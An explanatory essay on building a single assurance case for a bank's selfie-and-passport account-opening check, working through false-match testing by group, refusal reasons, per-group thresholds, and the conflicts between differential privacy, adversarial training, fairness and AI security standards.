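In *AI Security Assurance*, Shukla, Wen and Katt (2025) define security assurance as confidence that a system meets its "security and ethical requirements", where the ethical ones cover privacy, bias and transparency. Their framework measures the two kinds of requirement separately, along with threats and vulnerabilities, and expresses the resulting confidence as a level from basic to high. They have not yet tried it on a real system. A bank can use a single case without defining security so broadly, by keeping each property as a separate claim with its own result. A single case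 is useful in practice because a change that strengthens one property often weakens another, which could easily go unnoticed in separate reports on security, fairness and explainability.

### Opening an account with a selfie

Suppose new customers open an account by photographing their passport and taking a selfie. As before, the software accepts anyone whose similarity score passes a threshold. The most likely attacker is an impostor with somebody else's passport. Another possible attacker is an employee or supplier who could alter the software.

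The top claim is that the check keeps impostors out and lets rightful applicants in, whatever group they belong to, and gives everyone it refuses a reason that does not help an impostor. This breaks down into five claims, all of which must hold. The bank needs a claim about rightful applicants because a check that refused everyone would still keep out every impostor. The bank defines 12 groups by combining two sexes, two age ranges and three regions of birth. All the numbers in this case are illustrative.

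| Claim | Evidence | Threshold | Owner | Re-test when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The check rarely accepts impostors in any group | 100,000 comparisons per group between different people of the same sex and similar age | At most 4 false matches in each group | Head of fraud | The software or threshold changes, and every year |
| It accepts most rightful applicants in every group | 1,000 genuine attempts per group | At most 5% rejected in each group | Head of customer service | Rejections in any group rise by half in a month |
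| Nobody can tamper with it unnoticed | Daily comparison of the software's digital fingerprint with the tested version, and 300 attempts with each known type of fake selfie | Every fingerprint matches and no fake succeeds | Head of IT security | The supplier changes anything, or a new type of fake appears |
| Everyone it refuses gets a correct reason | Staff review of 400 refusals | A reason every time, correct in at least 95% of cases | Head of compliance | The messages change, or successful appeals increase |
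| The reasons do not help impostors | Attempts by two test teams, only one of which sees the reasons | Success rates differ by at most one percentage point | Head of fraud | The messages or the number of permitted attempts change |

The limit on impostors is a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, the bank could test this with 30,000 comparisons per group and require no false matches. But good software would usually fail this test. If its true rate were 1 in 100,000, it would have a 74% chance of passing in one group and only a 3% chance of passing in all 12.

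A larger test that tolerates a few false matches works better. If the bank expects λ false matches, the chance of seeing at most four is about

e^−λ × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24)

In 100,000 comparisons, the good software would produce one false match on average, and it would have about a 96% chance of passing in all 12 groups. A group whose true rate was 1 in 10,000 would produce ten on average and have a 3% chance of passing. Testing more groups doesn't weaken this protection, because the case fails if any group fails. But repeating a failed test does, and a bank that allowed itself five tries would pass that group about 14% of the time.

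The bank could get 100,000 comparisons from 317 volunteers per group by pairing each person's selfie with everybody else's passport. These comparisons are not independent, since each face appears in hundreds of them. One volunteer whose face resembles many others could account for several false matches, so the uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

A matching fingerprint is evidence against tampering because it shows that the bank is running the software it tested. It can't rule out a backdoor hidden by the supplier, so the case should list the supplier's honesty as an assumption, along with any supporting evidence, such as training records. The 300 failed attempts with one type of fake put that type's success rate below about 1%, but this estimate doesn't cover types that nobody tested.

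### A reason that helps the customer and not the impostor

Feature attribution is of little use to a refused applicant, who can't do anything about the contribution of particular pixels. Better reasons are that the selfie is too dark, that the passport has expired, or that the two faces don't match. The bank can test some of these directly. If darkness was the real reason, a brighter selfie of the same person should pass. If it still fails, the bank has told an honest customer to fix the wrong problem.

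The similarity score would be a more precise explanation, but it would also help an impostor, who could edit the selfie slightly after each attempt, keep the changes that raised the score and discard the rest. A score with 1,000 possible values reveals up to about 10 bits of information per attempt, because 2^10 is about 1,000, while a choice of eight messages reveals at most 3 bits. If the account locks after three attempts, the messages reveal at most 9 bits in total, compared with up to about 30 for the scores.

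The test teams check whether the remaining information matters. If about 1% of attempts succeed, each team needs roughly 760 attempts to measure the difference between their success rates to within one percentage point. The bank should also look for messages that reveal something about the passport's owner. Telling an impostor that the owner already has an account would breach confidentiality even if the impostor never got in.

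The message "The faces do not match" is safe to send but doesn't tell an honest applicant what to correct. The bank can offer the applicant an appointment at a branch and explain the result in more detail once an employee has confirmed their identity, so an impostor would have to deceive the employee to get that explanation.

### One threshold for everyone or one per group

Now suppose that the claim about impostors fails the check in one group. To keep the arithmetic short, this example has only two groups, A and B, and B supplies 10% of the 100,000 rightful applicants each year. Scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Impostors' scores centre on 0 in group A and 0.6 in group B, while rightful applicants' scores centre on 6 in both groups.

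| Policy | False match rate, A | False match rate, B | Rightful applicants rejected, A | Rightful applicants rejected, B | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.72 for everyone | 1 in 10,000 | 9 in 10,000 | 1.1% | 1.1% | about 1,130 |
| 3.72 for A, 4.32 for B | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1% | 4.6% | about 1,480 |
| 4.32 for everyone | 1 in 127,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% | 4.6% | about 4,640 |

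The lenient threshold treats rightful applicants equally but leaves people in group B nine times as exposed to impostors. Separate thresholds equalise the protection and add few rejections overall, but all the added rejections fall on group B. The strict threshold gives both groups enough protection and the same rejection rate, but it turns away about 3,500 more people than the lenient one, most of them from group A, which was already within the limit.

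Separate thresholds carry the greatest legal risk if the groups are ethnic. Under EU and British law, treating someone less favourably because of their ethnicity is direct discrimination, which a company can almost never justify. A uniform rule that burdens one group more may be indirect discrimination, but a company can defend it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The bank could argue that a stricter threshold favours group B because it protects their identities, but a rejected applicant from group B would disagree. The bank would also have to collect or infer everyone's ethnicity, which the GDPR treats as specially protected data.

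Separate thresholds also give attackers a new target. If applicants state their own group, an impostor using the passport of someone in group B can claim to belong to group A and get the lenient threshold. If software infers the group from the selfie, the impostor can try to fool that software too. Thresholds based on sex or age are harder to manipulate because the bank can take both from the passport, but they may not be lawful.

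A single threshold with a second check for borderline scores avoids most of these problems. Everybody who scores between 3.72 and some higher value might have to scan their passport's chip with their phone or make a video call. If the second check stops 99% of the impostors who reach it, about 4% of rightful applicants would have to take it for group B to come within the limit. If it stops only 90%, the band has to be much wider, and about 11% would have to take it. The bank has to test the second check by group too, since an employee on a video call may also find some faces harder to tell apart.

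### Privacy protection that costs small groups more

Suppose the supplier wants to protect the people whose photographs trained the software. It could use differential privacy, the limit on any one record's influence mentioned earlier. Let M be the training procedure, D and D′ two datasets that differ in one record, and S any set of possible results. The guarantee is

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

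A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. In the usual method, the developer computes how each record would change the model's parameters at each training step, shortens (clips) any change above a fixed length, and adds random noise.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed that differential privacy reduces accuracy most for small groups. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits but kept only 500 of the 5,851 examples of the digit 8. Adding differential privacy reduced accuracy from 97% to 77% on the 8s, but only from 99% to 98% on the more common 2s. This happened even though the formal privacy guarantee was not strong, since an ε of 6.23 allows one record to multiply the probability of an outcome by up to about 500.

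Clipping explains part of the effect. Early in ordinary training, the average change for the rare 8s had a length of 12, against less than 3 for the other digits. The network needed those large changes because each batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. A limit of 1 cuts a change of 12 and a change of 3 to the same length, and the noise then obscures more of what the network can learn from a few examples. Clipping alone gave 93% accuracy on the 8s, so most of the loss came from combining it with noise.

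Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in a network that classified faces by gender after training on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces. Privacy protection lowered accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. Classifying gender differs from matching a selfie with a passport, so the bank should treat the result as a warning and measure the effect on its own software.

Later work has reduced the conflict but not removed it. A 2023 study by de Oliveira and others suggested that the unfairness mostly disappears if developers choose training settings, such as the learning rate, specifically for the private model. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues tested this on six datasets in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025). Choosing settings this way raised overall accuracy on all six, but it reduced the accuracy gap between groups on only three. The other three included both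 image datasets, one of them of faces. A training method designed to reduce the unfairness was not reliably better either. Trying many settings also leaks some additional information about the training data.

The privacy risk also differs between groups. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) proposes a variant that evens out this risk. In over 90% of cases, the variant did not increase the risk for the better-protected groups. However, it slightly lowered accuracy and left existing differences in the model's decisions in place.

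### Resistance to attack that some groups do not get

An impostor might change a selfie's score by altering the image in ways a person would hardly notice. Adversarial training defends against this by generating such images during training and teaching the model to classify them correctly. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that the benefit was very uneven across the classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with equal numbers in each class.

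| Error rate | Cats | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, ordinary training | 11.3% | 1.8% |
| Ordinary images, adversarial training | 34.8% | 6.1% |
| Attacked images, ordinary training | 100% | 100% |
| Attacked images, adversarial training | 82.7% | 34.3% |

Adversarial training reduced accuracy on ordinary images more for cats, and gave them much less protection. The classes were the same size, so a shortage of cat pictures can't explain this. Xu and colleagues argue that adversarial training favours classes that are already easy to classify. In a simplified case with two classes, they proved that it moves the decision boundary towards the class whose examples are more spread out, so the model misclassifies more of them.

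This experiment compared kinds of object, not groups of people. Xu and colleagues suggest that a face recognition system could give different ethnic communities different levels of safety for the same reason, but they did not test one. The bank could check for such differences by running its attacks separately for each group. *GF-Score* (2026) describes a way to measure such gaps between classes in an existing model without attacking or retraining it.

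Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, tried to get robustness and fairness from the same training procedure. They used a standard set of census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and let the attacker alter six numerical fields, such as age and working hours. During training, they limited the gap between men's and women's average predicted probabilities of earning that much. The results below are for a small neural network under the strongest attack, with the gap limited to about 12 percentage points. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on high earners and accuracy on everyone else, and a positive gap means men got more favourable predictions.

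| Training | Balanced accuracy | Gap among everyone | Gap among actual high earners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.8% | 24.2 points | 6.4 points |
| Adversarial | 74.2% | 18.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Adversarial with the limit | 71.1% | 9.6 points | −9.8 points |

The limit halved the overall gap and kept most of the gain in robustness. But among people who really were high earners, it turned an advantage for men into an equally large one for women, so the model was no fairer by the standard of equal opportunity. Someone who looked only at the overall gap would miss this and call the limit a clear success. The study covers one dataset and small models, with three runs of each, and the last column varied by about five points between runs. The result is still a good reason for an assurance case to name the exact error rate it limits instead of claiming that a system is "fair".

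### Testing every claim after every defence

These conflicts are part of a wider pattern. *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveys how a defence against one risk affects the others.

| Defence | Main purpose | Risks that can increase |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Resist altered inputs | Unequal accuracy, membership inference, model extraction |
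| Removing unusual training records | Resist data poisoning | Unequal accuracy, membership inference against the remaining records |
| Differential privacy | Resist membership inference | Unequal accuracy, altered inputs |
| Group fairness constraints | Reduce unequal treatment | Altered inputs, data poisoning, membership inference |
| Explanations | Help people find unfairness | Model extraction, membership inference, altered inputs, data poisoning |

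A filter that removes unusual face photographs to catch poisoned ones may also discard genuine photographs from a group with few examples, because they differ from the majority. The last row includes an attack in which someone poisons the training data so that a discriminatory model produces innocent-looking explanations.

Duddu and colleagues suggest that most of these effects come from overfitting (doing much better on training data than on new data) and memorising individual records. For example, a model under a fairness constraint may memorise some records from a small group to get them right, which exposes those records to membership inference. The table gives only the direction of each effect, and some of the evidence conflicts. In at least one study, differential privacy with suitable settings made a model more resistant to altered inputs. Defences can also help each other. For example,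 a fairness constraint can make it harder to infer somebody's ethnicity from a model's answers.

Since nobody can reliably predict these effects from a table, the bank should retest all five claims whenever it adds a defence for one of them. *Amulet* (2025) is a software library that lets developers apply a defence and measure its effect on the other risks.

Suppose adversarial training stops a new type of fake selfie but raises the false match rate in one group from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5,000. The head of IT security would want to keep the new training and the head of fraud would not, and both would be right about their own claim. Somebody senior to both has to decide, and should write down the options, the results and the reason for the choice, so that the next person who wants to change the software knows what went wrong last time.

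### What the standards ask for

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, comes closest to a single assurance case for security, explainability and fairness. It covers six dimensions of trustworthiness: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each dimension, the assessor analyses the risks, sets objectives and criteria, and records the measures that meet them. The assessor can then address conflicts between the dimensions in a final assessment across all six.

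In *Trustworthy AI Operations*, Fink, Helmer and colleagues (2026) count more than 200 criteria in this catalogue and say that a system is trustworthy only if it has suitable measures in all six dimensions. This agrees with the rule that every claim in the bank's case must hold. Their method for building such requirements into everyday development includes decision records and a catalogue of metrics. But they leave each company to decide how much risk it will accept, so the bank still has to set its limit of 1 in 10,000 itself.

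ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certificate can show that the bank has a process for assessing risks and assigning responsibility, but not that the face check has an acceptable false match rate in every group.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, is most relevant to the claim about tampering. In the scope statement reproduced by EVS, Estonia's standards body, AI security is a subset of cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, the standard contains 13 principles for five phases of a system's life and covers threats such as data poisoning. EVS does not link the standard to any EU directive or regulation, so a bank is more likely to encounter it in a contract than in a law.

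The American equivalent is still a draft. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, apply NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. NIST describes the three areas of focus as securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and stopping attacks that use AI. The first covers tampering with the face check, and the third would cover AI-generated selfies. Comments on the draft closed in January 2026, and NIST is still reviewing them, according to its project page, now named *Cyber SI Profile*.

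A bank that followed only the two cybersecurity documents would have good support for its claim about tampering, but it should not assume that this also covers false matches by group or the quality of the reasons it gives. The Fraunhofer catalogue is the best of the four as a checklist for the whole case, though it is voluntary and can't supply the thresholds.

### The same case for a hospital

For a hospital's diagnostic model, the most dangerous error is usually a missed disease, so the main claim would limit missed cases in every group of patients. The evidence is harder to collect, because the hospital needs patients whose diagnosis doctors have confirmed by other means. To show that the model misses no more than 5% of cases in a group, the hospital needs about 60 confirmed cases without a miss, which could take years for a rare disease. Attackers are less of a concern than they are for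 a bank, although someone could still alter scans or poison the training data. Shortcuts are a greater concern, so the hospital should re-test the model when it installs a new scanner. The model's reasons would go mainly to doctors, who can use more detail than an applicant and have little motive to fool the model, so the limits on those reasons would mostly protect patients' records. Separate thresholds may also be easier to defend, because doctors already use different normal ranges for men and women in some blood tests. A hospital could justify a different threshold if it had good evidence that the same result means something different in the two groups.
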